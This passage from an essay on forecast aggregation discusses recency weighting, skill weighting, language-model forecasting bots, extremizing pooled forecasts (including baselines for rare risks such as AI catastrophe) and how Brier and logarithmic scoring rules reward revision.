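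Keeping only the newest forecasts can make a small panel's pooled odds much less reliable. Suppose the organisers keep only the newest two of the original nine forecasts, which ranged from 0.1% to 20%. If chance determines which two are newest, the pooled odds will typically differ from those of the whole panel by a factor of about three, which is as large as the effect of the failed safety test. With 100 people whose opinions vary as much, keeping the newest 20 would typically change the pooled odds by a factor of 1.4. Most panels on AI risk are far smaller than a popular Metaculus question, so discarding 80% of their forecasts would make the pooled odds too unreliable.

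The forecasters who return to revise may also not be a random sample. People who follow AI closely, and worry about it, are likely to see a report about a failed safety test first. Suppose again that the four highest of the nine triple their forecasts. Those forecasts are now the four newest, so Metaculus's formula gives them 68% of the weight. The weighted median will be 9% or 15%, depending on the order in which they were revised. If all nine forecasters had tripled their forecasts, the unweighted median would have been only 6%, so correcting for stale forecasts has made a pool that was too slow overshoot.

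Sceptics who read the report and see no reason to revise may add to the problem if they don't resubmit their forecasts, because the organisers would then treat those forecasts as out of date and give them less weight. Newcomers can also distort the pool, since someone who joins because of an alarming headline may know less about the subject than the people whose forecasts hers replace.

Organisers can avoid some of these errors by comparing each person's new forecast with their old one. If everyone who returned tripled their forecast, the organisers could provisionally triple the forecasts of those who didn't return, which would take the median from 2% to 6% without giving the worried members extra weight. This assumes that the absent members would react as the others did. To check, the organisers could pick ten absent members at random and pay them to look at the question again. They would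 probably learn more from this than from any weighting formula. Outside researchers often can't compare individuals' old and new forecasts. The Metaculus data that Hassoun and colleagues used didn't identify individual forecasters, so they couldn't distinguish a shift in opinion from a change in who was answering.

### Weights for skill

Organisers may want to give more weight to forecasters who are known to be better than others. In a talk on identifying good forecasters, Himmelstein (2021) listed intelligence, good calibration and a habit of revising in small steps as signs of skill, but said that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any of them. However, a forecaster has no accuracy record until some of her questions have closed.

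Giving more weight to skilled forecasters doesn't always make a pooled forecast much more accurate. Until November 2024, Metaculus published a second pooled forecast that gave more weight to users with good records and corrected for typical errors. On questions that closed in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the recency-weighted median (lower is better). Over all questions, the scores were 0.122 for the second forecast and 0.127 for the median, according to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*.

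Relying only on the best forecasters can make a pool worse. For each question, a Metaculus employee separately pooled the forecasts of the 5 to 30 users with the highest reputation, based on their performance before the question opened. The top five did worse on average than all the other users combined. The top 20 or more did better than the others, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. No group of top users clearly beat the whole crowd. Removing the users with the lowest reputation also made the pool slightly worse, perhaps because many of them were new rather than bad.

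Outdated forecasts may explain part of this. A commenter on the post suggested that the best users might often have old forecasts, and the author noted that over two years a large crowd has an advantage simply because somebody is always updating. Ten excellent forecasters who forecast only once may be more accurate than 200 ordinary ones at first, but less accurate months later if some of the 200 keep updating.

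*Crowd Prediction Systems*, a study of a large, multi-year forecasting competition, reports the opposite result. Small groups of elite forecasters were more accurate than larger groups of less skilled ones, whether they traded in a market or entered forecasts in teams. The two studies chose and organised their forecasters differently. The Metaculus users were mostly unpaid and answered whatever interested them, and according to the post, people whom an organisation selects, pays and holds accountable would probably try harder. For a small panel on AI risk, a few skilled people who agree to review their forecasts monthly may therefore be better than a large crowd whose members gradually stop taking part.

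Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, propose weighting people by what they contribute to the group. Their method compares the pool's accuracy with and without each person and counts only those who improve it. A forecaster who agrees with everyone else contributes little, even if accurate. The method could give a panel's early revisers more influence, because someone who revises weeks before the others contributes a great deal if she is right.

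Organisers could also give more weight to people who revise often. Frequent revisers did better in the Good Judgment Project, but there they had nothing to gain from trivial changes. If each revision increased a person's weight, some would move their forecasts up and down by a tenth of a point.

All these weights depend on questions that have already closed. In the XPT, accuracy on such questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-run risk, so weighting by accuracy would have favoured neither high nor low estimates of extinction. Such weighting might still have been useful for questions about next year's AI systems if the organisers measured skill on AI questions separately, since the specialists' lead on AI didn't extend to climate technology.

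### Forecasters that never go stale

A language model can read the news and answer the same question every morning at little cost, so its forecasts never have to be more than a day old. Whether this would help a pool depends on how accurate these automated forecasters (bots) are and how well they respond to what they read.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's own results and about 80 other publications, finds that professional forecasters still outperform bots, based on four quarterly contests between them. It also reports that among the winning bots of autumn 2025, the practice that best distinguished the stronger ones was limiting their forecasts so that they never came too close to 0% or 100%. This is sensible for a bot that is sometimes badly overconfident, but it prevents useful forecasts of rare disasters. A bot with a 1% minimum can't match a panel's forecast of a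 0.4% chance of extinction, and it will still give 1% if new evidence moves the panel's forecast to 0.1% or 0.9%.

Metaculus leaves bots out of its pooled forecasts by default, and its recency formula is a good reason to do so. In a pool of six people and three bots, bots that answered every day would always have the three newest forecasts and together carry 56% of the weight. They would largely decide the weighted median, even if all six people disagreed with them. Running many copies of one bot would also add little information, because the copies would share the same errors.

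There is also evidence that language models revise their forecasts badly. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) introduce EvolveCast, a test that uses 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something might have happened, and searched for a matching news article from the preceding week. This gave them 1,613 question-and-article pairs. In a check of 20 pairs, 90% of the articles were relevant.

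Yuan and colleagues asked six small, openly available models for forecasts before and after showing them a news article, and compared each change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period. The models mostly revised too little. The direction of their revisions (up, down or none) matched the crowd's in 22% to 35% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 33% for random guessing. When asked only for the direction, without probabilities, the best model matched in close to 49% of cases, so the models could often tell which way to revise but not by how much. Adding all the earlier articles made the two larger reasoning models worse, and showing the models the crowd's forecast didn't help.

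Part of this may come from the answer format. The models gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't revise them by less than about ten percentage points. Yuan and colleagues got similar results with a measure based on the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer, but that is an odd way to measure a belief about the world.

The human crowd is also a questionable yardstick, because its pooled forecast includes stale individual forecasts. If the news justified a rise of 15 points and the crowd had risen by only 5 because most members hadn't yet revised, a model that rose by 15 would score worse than one that rose by 5. Yuan and colleagues had a fair reason for choosing the crowd, since the final outcome doesn't show what a reasonable forecast would have been on the day of the news. They put the crowd's figures through a formula that leaves 50% unchanged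 but turns 100% into 73%. A crowd that went from 60% to 90% in favour of the eventual outcome would count as having moved only 13 points. On questions like that, the formula makes the models look less cautious than they are, so it can't explain why they seemed to revise too little.

Larger models have shown a related fault while reasoning without any news. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, rely on the rule that expected revisions are zero, which means that nobody should be able to predict a revision from the forecast that preceded it. They estimate the equation

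change in forecast = a + M × (starting forecast) + random error

A careful reasoner should have an M of zero. If M is positive, forecasts that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, as though reasoning reinforced the model's first opinion. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three kinds of instructions and three kinds of questions. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. On forecasting questions, M averaged 0.037, so the gap between a question that started at 80% and one that started at 20% would grow by about two percentage points with each step of reasoning. Models with an M further from zero also tended to make less accurate forecasts.

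When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, M never differed significantly from zero. This suggests that designers could reduce the fault by making a bot consider the other side, although instructions to think critically had little effect overall.

He and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, judge how confident each step of the reasoning sounded. Some models may start with cautious wording and become more definite as they write, which GPT-4o could mistake for growing confidence. The correlation with poor accuracy is some evidence against that explanation. The bigger limitation for a forecasting panel is that the experiment didn't test how the models responded to outside evidence. A model could become more confident in its first opinion when reasoning alone and still respond well to a surprising report.

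Neither study covers the models released in 2026, which are much more capable than those tested. The models in EvolveCast were small even for early 2025, with at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their caution is weak evidence of how a bot built on the strongest systems would behave.

Researchers could measure how such a bot revises its forecasts much more easily than they can for people. They can ask it the same question with and without an article to isolate the effect of the news, and repeat the question without any news to see how much its answers vary by chance. They can also run it on hundreds of short-term questions and regress its errors on its revisions, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko did for inflation forecasts. If they found that it usually made only half of the justified revision in log odds, they could double its revisions. They would then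 treat a move from 2% to 4% as a move from 2% to about 8%. But this correction would come from questions about elections and product launches, and it might be wrong for a question about catastrophe.

For now, organisers might do better to use bots to decide when to consult people. A bot could check every open question each day, and the organisers would ask the panel to revisit any on which the bot's own forecast had changed sharply. A false alarm would take up a few minutes of the panellists' time, and the bot's forecasts wouldn't enter the pool. A bot that revised too little would miss some important news, so the organisers would still need to schedule regular reviews.

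## Why averages react too weakly, and what extremizing does

A pooled forecast can underreact even when every forecaster updates promptly and correctly. Suppose two forecasters both start at 1% for an AI catastrophe. One reads a confidential report on a failed safety test, and the other interviews engineers who have watched a different system hide its mistakes. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5, so each forecaster moves to 4.8%. The median, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds are all 4.8% as well. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 25 and forecast 20%.

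Each forecaster's log odds have risen by 1.61, and so has the average, but the combined evidence justifies a rise of 3.22. With four such forecasters, the average would still be 4.8%, while their combined evidence would support 86%. This is one way a consensus can revise too slowly, as it does in the regressions on inflation forecasts, even when its members do not.

If the pieces of evidence are independent, there is an exact formula for combining n forecasts, which Babichenko and Garber (2018), in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, give in terms of probabilities. It is simpler in odds:

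combined odds = product of everyone's odds / (starting odds)^(n − 1)

For the two forecasters, this is 0.0505 × 0.0505 / 0.0101, or odds of about 0.25, which is a probability of 20%. Dividing by the starting odds is necessary because each forecaster's odds already include them, so multiplying alone would count them twice.

### Shared and separate evidence

The right pooled forecast would be 4.8% if both forecasters had read the same report, and about 10% if half of each forecaster's evidence, measured in log odds, was also known to the other.

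Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket containing a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. Anyone who sees this should raise their probability that the coin has two heads from 1/2 to 2/3. If two people watched the same flip, the pooled forecast should be 2/3, but if they watched different flips of the coin and both landed heads, it should be 4/5. Both people say 2/3 either way, so organisers can't tell from the forecasts alone which pooled answer is right.

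Their general model treats everything anyone could know about an event as many small pieces of information, some pointing towards the event and some against it. Each forecaster sees the total of some of the pieces and gives the correct probability based on that total. Suppose two forecasters each have a fifth of all the information. On a scale similar to log odds, the median correction multiplies their average forecast by 2.3 if they share nothing, 1.4 if they share half of what they know, and 1 if they share everything. The right correction varies widely between cases and can be below 1. The model assumes that the event has a 50% chance before anyone learns anything, so these figures don't apply to rare risks.

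When experts share some of their evidence, sometimes no formula can recover the right probability from their forecasts alone. In an example from Babichenko and Garber, an event has a 50% chance, and three independent tests are each right three times in four. One expert sees tests 1 and 2, and the other sees tests 2 and 3. If test 2 is positive and the others are negative, each expert sees one positive and one negative result and forecasts 50%, though the three tests together support 25%. If all three results are reversed, both experts still forecast 50%, but the right probability is 75%. To distinguish the two cases, organisers would have to ask the experts for their evidence.

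Even separate pieces of evidence may not add up fully. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A forecaster who sees one flip land heads should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin will land heads tomorrow. Two separate flips that both land heads support 3/4, not the 4/5 that the formula gives, because each flip is evidence about tomorrow only through what it shows about the coin.

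Evidence about the speed of AI progress has the same limitation. The forecaster who gave a 2% chance of catastrophe with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress thought rapid progress had a 20% chance, so her overall forecast was 3.6%. Suppose five people start with her estimates, and each finds separate evidence that is four times as probable under rapid progress as under slow progress. Each raises the chance of rapid progress to 50% and the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Together, the evidence makes rapid progress nearly certain, so the pooled forecast should be just under 10%, but the formula for independent evidence would give 35%.

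### Results from the Good Judgment Project

Extremizing is a rough correction for averaging. The usual version takes a pooled forecast p and replaces it with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

which multiplies its log odds by a. With a at 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84% and one of 30% becomes 16%. A forecast of 50% doesn't change.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why extremizing might help. Random errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale. If the best possible forecast is 99%, an error can raise it by at most one point but could lower it by almost 99. Errors therefore pull the arithmetic mean towards 50%, though they don't pull the median in the same way. Forecasters who know that they lack information also stay closer to 50% than their own evidence suggests. This is sensible for each of them, but the group has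 more information than any one member, so even the median is too close to 50%.

The researchers tested this on 80 two-answer questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, which had nearly 2,000 participants. For each question, they divided the forecasters into a more expert half and a less expert half, based on their self-ratings. Then they looked for the exponent a that gave the best (lowest) Brier score.

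| Group and pooling method | Best exponent | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremizing improved scores by 9% to 29%. The mean needed more correction than the median, as expected from the argument about random errors. The less expert group's mean was the worst of the four pools before extremizing and the best afterwards.

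The more expert group's forecasts needed less extremizing, which Baron and colleagues attribute to experts having more of the available information. But in Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's model, forecasts from people who know more need more extremizing if the proportion of information they share stays the same. Both can be right if the experts in the tournament had mostly read the same things.

These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the exponents using the same questions they used to measure the improvement. Leaving out one question at a time hardly changed the exponents. However, they had already excluded a question they considered misleading, on which the mean was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing does the most damage on such questions. They later found cases where the best exponent was below 1, presumably because people's forecasts were much too extreme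 to begin with.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) also supports extremizing. It used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, which is more questions than most AI panels will ever see settled. Extremizing an average of log odds was more accurate than several widely used ways of pooling.

### Rare risks and the 50% baseline

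The usual extremizing formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it can lower the forecast for a rare risk when the evidence supports raising it. Suppose the members of a panel all started with a 1% forecast of catastrophe, and each then saw separate evidence that raised their forecast to 3%. The usual formula doubles the log odds of the pooled 3% forecast, which lowers it to about 0.1%. The pooled forecast should instead move further from the 1% starting point. Doubling its distance from 1% in log odds gives about 8.7%.

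The table shows what happens to a 3% forecast when organisers double its distance from different baselines.

| Baseline | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% |
| 1% | 8.7% |
| 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives an example of the same issue. Two doctors each give a patient a 90% chance of being healthy, one after a scan and the other after a blood test. If fewer than 90% of such patients are healthy, both results were reassuring, and the combined forecast should be above 90%, which no mean or median of the two forecasts can produce. If 95% are healthy, each result lowered the patient's chance of being healthy from 95% to 90%, and the combined forecast should be only 81%.

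Random error can be a good reason to lower a small forecast. Suppose the best possible forecast is 1%, and two people misjudge the odds by a factor of ten in opposite directions, so that one says 0.1% and the other 9.2%. Their arithmetic mean is 4.6%, which is much too high. The geometric mean of their odds gives 1%, so organisers can avoid this error by using that average, without extremizing.

The baseline can also affect a ranking. If organisers use the same baseline and factor for every danger, the order stays the same. But suppose a panel puts nuclear war at 4% and AI at 2%, and the organisers choose baselines of 5% for nuclear war and 1% for AI. Doubling each forecast's distance from its baseline, measured in log-odds, lowers the nuclear war forecast to 3.2% and raises the AI forecast to 4.0%, which puts AI first.

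### Extremizing from a prior

Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that an average should move away from the marginal mean, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of the event before anyone has specific information. Neyman and Tim Roughgarden studied a method of this kind in 2021. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, adapts it to log odds:

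extremized log odds = baseline + d × (average log odds − baseline)

Neyman and Roughgarden imagined an adversary who chooses what each expert knows to make the pooled forecast as bad as possible. They assumed, roughly, that another expert's information adds less when the group already knows more. The best value of d then approaches 1.73 as the number of experts grows. According to Sevilla, this is within the range that the study of 69 geopolitical events supported.

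Sevilla tried the method on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight. The plain average of log odds had a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing from 50% improved it to 0.111, and extremizing from 36% improved it to 0.106, so half of the gain came from the choice of baseline. 36% of these questions had resolved yes. Nobody could have known that share exactly in advance, but it had been fairly stable over time.

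Neyman had doubts about this use of the method. He and Roughgarden had designed it for estimates of quantities, and it wasn't clear to him what the baseline means for a probability. He also thought organisers should ultimately choose the factor from data. One of the two authors added in the comments that organisers should probably extremize less when forecasters agree closely, because agreement suggests they have the same information.

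### A baseline for an unprecedented event

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the historical rate is zero, and the log odds of zero are undefined. The 36% from Metaculus can't replace the historical rate, because it depends on which questions people choose to ask.

A reader of Sevilla's post suggested using an earlier pooled forecast on the same question as the baseline for extremizing. This works if forecasters have since gathered separate evidence, but not if they have all read the same news. Suppose nine forecasters all gave 2% last year, and a published safety test with a likelihood ratio of 10 has since moved them all to 17%. The pooled forecast already fully reflects the test. If the organisers double its distance from 2% in log-odds, they get 67%, which would be right only if there had been two independent tests of that strength.

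Any fixed baseline has this problem. The baseline changes the level of the extremized forecast, but a factor of 2 always doubles the pool's revisions in log odds, whether the news was public or private. To avoid counting public news twice, the organisers would have to raise the baseline to 17% as well. So the baseline should be the forecast of a careful person who knows only the information that everyone on the panel shares, and estimating that forecast may be nearly as hard as answering the original question.

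The same reader proposed taking the baseline from forecasters who are good with probabilities but know little about the subject, and asking them not to research it. XPT's superforecasters don't fit that description, because they had already heard the specialists' arguments and found them unconvincing. Their 0.38% forecast for AI extinction therefore can't stand in for what the specialists believed before they learned anything about the subject. Using it as the baseline anyway, and extremizing with a factor of 1.73, would raise the specialists' 3% to about 12%.

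A slower approach would be to ask each panellist for a starting probability, the main pieces of evidence since then, and a likelihood ratio for each piece. The organisers could then count each piece once, however many panellists mentioned it. Panellists may misremember their starting probabilities, but their lists would at least show how much evidence they shared.

### Using extremizing to lower an AGI forecast

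Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, ran an essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. AGI here meant AI that could do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) argued for 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary steps.

In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a separate argument based on extremizing. They borrow an example from Tetlock in which ten advisers each tell a president that a raid has a 70% chance of success. If the advisers are clones with the same information, he should believe 70%. If they have different evidence, such as satellite images, decoded messages and conversations with informants, he should be more confident than any of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that a judge who reads ten essays that all put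 AGI by 2043 at about 20% should likewise go lower, perhaps to 10% or 7%, because the essays will undoubtedly use different sources and perspectives.

Lowering an estimate from 20% to 10% or 7% multiplies the log odds by about 1.6 or 1.9, which is consistent with the tournament results for a baseline of 50%. But in the next appendix they suggest that 9% might be a neutral baseline, because they can list 20 kinds of future without transformative AGI and only two with it. They accept that another list could give 91%. With a baseline of 9%, ten independent essays at 20% would be evidence in favour of AGI, and the same factors would raise the judge's estimate to between 30% and 36%.

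The assumption that the essays draw on different sources is also doubtful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't show that the essays' information would be independent, and AI forecasters often rely on the same few measurements. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, twice moved their dates in 2026 at least partly because of new results from METR. Ten essays may agree on 20% because they rely on the same source. Entrants could still bring different expertise, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did with biology and semiconductors, but a judge would need to compare their evidence before deciding how far to extremize.

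Rejecting this argument doesn't affect their main case, because their 0.4% doesn't depend on it. But it does remove their reason for thinking that a consensus at 20% should lead a judge to a lower estimate.

### Pooling when nobody knows the baseline

Some theorists have looked for pooling rules that work reasonably well whatever the baseline is. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) judge a rule by its regret, which is the most by which its expected squared error can exceed that of someone who knows all the evidence and how to interpret it. Always answering 50% has a regret of 0.25, and no rule can guarantee less without some restriction on what two experts might know. Each expert might hold a clue that is useless alone but settles the question when combined with the other's, and both would then say 50%.

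If the two experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, organisers can use the average of their forecasts as a guess at the baseline. This limits the regret to 0.026, and no rule can get it below 0.0225. With many such experts and an unknown baseline, even the best rule is hardly better in the worst case than always forecasting 50%. But if the organisers know the baseline, they can combine independent evidence perfectly.

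These guarantees are of little use for rare risks. In the example that opened this section, both forecasters say 4.8%, so the rule estimates a baseline of 4.8% and does not change the pooled forecast. A regret of 0.0225 is also too large to be reassuring when the risk is small, because someone who always gave a 2% risk a probability of zero would have a regret of at most 0.02.

Forecasts can be easier to pool when forecasters partly neglect the base rate. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) studies pairs of experts who give the base rate less than its full weight in log odds. If the two forecasters who started at 1% give that base rate only half its weight, each effectively starts at about 9%, applies the likelihood ratio of 5 and says 33%. Multiplying their odds gives odds of 0.25, or a probability of 20%, which is the correct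 answer. Each forecaster has counted half of the base rate, so multiplying their odds counts it once, and the organisers don't need to know what it was.

Kong and colleagues find a rule with almost no regret for experts who neglect half of the base rate, whereas the regret is at least 0.0225 for experts who reason perfectly. But the organisers have to know how much the experts neglect the base rate. If the organisers averaged the two forecasts instead, they would publish 33%, which is too high but closer to the correct 20% than the 4.8% they would get by averaging perfect reasoners' forecasts. With ten forecasters, multiplication would work only if each gave the base rate a tenth of its proper weight. When the researchers collected real forecasts, some people ignored the base rate, some used it properly and some reported only the base rate. Across the whole sample, the simple average did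 better than the rules designed to correct for neglect.

Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, point out that a rule with low regret need not be calibrated, so events it puts at 20% may not happen 20% of the time. They show how to build calibrated pools from records of how experts judge different kinds of cases. Suppose three kinds of patient are equally common. One doctor gives kinds A and B a 30% chance of illness, and another gives kind A 10%. If both doctors are calibrated, kind B must have a 50% chance, though neither doctor gave that figure. The method requires knowing how common each kind of case is, and no comparable records exist for AI catastrophes.

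### When not to extremize

Organisers should be wary of extremizing after panel members have discussed their evidence or seen each other's forecasts, because their new forecasts already include what they learned from one another. For the same reason, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar recommend averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together.

Extremizing is also the wrong remedy for stale forecasts. In the earlier example, 100 people revise from 2% to 17% as they gradually return to a question. To correct the geometric mean of odds for the missing revisions, organisers would have to multiply its distance from 2% by 3.8 after six months and by 1.4 after two years. A factor fitted at one time would be wrong at another, and any factor above 1 would be wrong if the people who hadn't revised had read the news and decided it didn't warrant a change.

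When individual forecasters overreact, their average needs less extremizing. Suppose the two forecasters at 1% react 50% too strongly in log odds, as Bordalo and colleagues estimated for economic forecasters. Each then moves to 10% instead of 4.8%. If they saw separate evidence, the right factor is 1.3 instead of 2. If they saw the same evidence, it is 0.67, and the organisers should move the pool back towards 1%.

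Forecasters may also agree on the evidence but disagree about what it means, as many in XPT seem to have done. Extremizing can't settle that kind of disagreement. If the organisers had doubled the log odds of each group's median for AI extinction, the gap in odds between specialists and superforecasters would have grown from eightfold to about 66-fold without any new evidence.

When many similar short-term questions have already resolved, organisers can choose an extremizing factor using some of them and check it on others. They can't do this for catastrophe by 2100, where a plausible change of baseline can matter more than all the evidence the panel has considered. It is safer to publish the plain median or geometric mean of odds as the main figure. If organisers also publish an extremized figure, they should state the baseline and factor so that readers can try others.

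## How scoring rules reward revision

Organisers can pool only the forecasts that people give them. After important news, a panellist has to return to the question, think about it and enter a new number. Whether she does depends partly on how revising will affect her score.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A simple way to score a forecast is to award the probability it gave to whatever happened, so that a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show the flaw in this rule. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who says 17% scores 0.72 on average. Saying 5% scores 0.80, and saying 0% scores even higher, so the rule rewards exaggeration. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

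The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write that Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't play. (The examples below use this version, not the Good Judgment Project's doubled one.)

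Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If an event has probability q and a forecaster states p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. She can't change the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The second term is zero only if she states q, so the Brier score is proper. That term is also the amount by which stating p instead of q worsens her expected score.

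The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score less. If she believes q and states p, she expects

q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

As p rises, this changes at the rate q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive while p is below q, zero when they are equal and negative above that. Her best answer is again q. The expected cost of a wrong answer is

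q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

### When organisers take the score

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they actually believe when they make a forecast. Whether it also rewards them for revising that forecast depends on how organisers combine scores over time.

Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, and the right probability is 10% until day 50, when news raises it to 60%. If a forecaster stays at 10%, her expected penalty on each of the remaining 50 days is (0.6 − 0.1)², or 0.25, higher than if she had moved to 60%. That is an average of 0.125 over the full 100 days. If the organisers score only her first forecast, staying at 10% adds no penalty, because 10% was right when she entered it.

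| What she does | First forecast only | Last day only | Average of all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to 60% on day 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to 35% on day 50 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| Goes to 60% on day 75 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Stays at 10% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Scoring only the forecast in place on the last day makes a forecaster revise eventually, but she can wait until the night before. Until then, anyone who consults the panel gets the old number. Averaging her scores over every day the question is open penalises this delay.

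Even on average, the Brier score penalizes underreaction only lightly. Because it squares the error, the forecaster avoids three quarters of the penalty by moving halfway, to 35%. She therefore has a strong reason to revise somewhat, but a much weaker one to make the rest of the revision.

These are expected penalties, so on a single question the forecaster who ignored the news can still score better than the one who took it into account. This happens if the event doesn't occur, which has a 40% chance. The expected difference between their scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 16 independent questions like this one.

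### Rare risks

The arithmetic changes when probabilities are close to zero. Suppose new evidence raises the right probability of an AI disaster from 0.1% to 1%, and a forecaster stays at 0.1%.

| Forecast she keeps | Right probability | Expected Brier cost | Expected logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

A forecaster who stays at 0.1% when 1% is right has missed a tenfold increase in the risk. Her expected penalty is smaller than the penalty for staying at 10% when 60% is right, by a factor of about 3,000 under the Brier score and about 53 under the logarithmic score. In a tournament that averages Brier scores across rare and ordinary questions, nobody would notice her mistake. With logarithmic scores, its effect would still be small but might show up.

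The choice of scoring rule matters less if all the events being forecast are equally rare. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% for the chance of an earthquake in each of 10,000 map cells. The Brier and logarithmic scores both clearly favoured the higher forecast if more than 12 cells had earthquakes, and the lower one if fewer than two did. To tell 0.1% from 1% in this way when 1% is right, organisers would need roughly 2,000 independent questions with the Brier score and 1,100 with the logarithmic score, far more than anyone has about AI disasters.

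The two rules can also rank forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules may do this even with unlimited data if the forecasters are imperfect. If the right probability is 0.5%, a forecast of 0.1% gets a better Brier score on average than one of 1%, because it is off by 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.5. The 1% forecast gets the better logarithmic score, because it is off by a factor of two instead of five. According to Serafini and colleagues, even a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast more than twice the right probability.

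A forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance gets her best expected Brier score by saying 1%, so *The problem with the Brier score* is too harsh in one respect when it concludes from examples like these that the rule encourages people to give very small or zero probabilities. But rounding down to zero worsens her expected score by only 0.0001, so she has almost no reason to be careful. Metaculus gives this as one reason for using logarithmic scores, which are more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, the ranges that contain many of the events it most wants to forecast.

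Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a wrong forecast has no limit. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't, and one who gives zero to an event that happens scores minus infinity. Organisers can prevent this by scoring any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that a logarithmic score with such a floor is no longer proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2% expects a score of −0.0144 if she reports 0.2% and −0.0138 if she reports zero. Reporting zero gives a better expected score for any belief below about 0.27%, so a sceptic whose estimate rose from 0.02% to 0.2% would have no reason to report the change.

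Metaculus accepts only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. Someone who believes the probability is 0.2% gets the best expected score by entering 0.2%. But a forecaster whose estimate rises from 0.01% to 0.1% has to enter 0.1% both times, so the site records no revision.

### Averaging over the life of a question

The Good Judgment Project rewarded people for keeping their forecasts current. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how researchers measure accuracy with the project's data. Researchers calculate a person's Brier score for each day of a question and average the daily scores. They then compare that average with other people's averages on the same question, so that nobody benefits from choosing easy questions.

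Metaculus also averages scores over time, and carries each forecast forward until its author replaces it. Its FAQ gives an example of a five-day question that resolves yes. The scores are logarithmic, rescaled so that 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New forecast | none | 40% | 70% | none | 80% |
| Score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 |

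The average is +27. If the forecaster had entered 40% on day 2 and never returned, it would have been about −26.

Metaculus tournaments use the peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. In the 100-day example, a forecaster who moves to 60% while the others stay at 10% expects to gain 75 points a day. If the others have all moved to 60% and she is still at 10%, she expects to lose 75 points a day. Revising raises her expected score by 75 points a day in both cases, because her own forecast doesn't affect the scores she is compared with.

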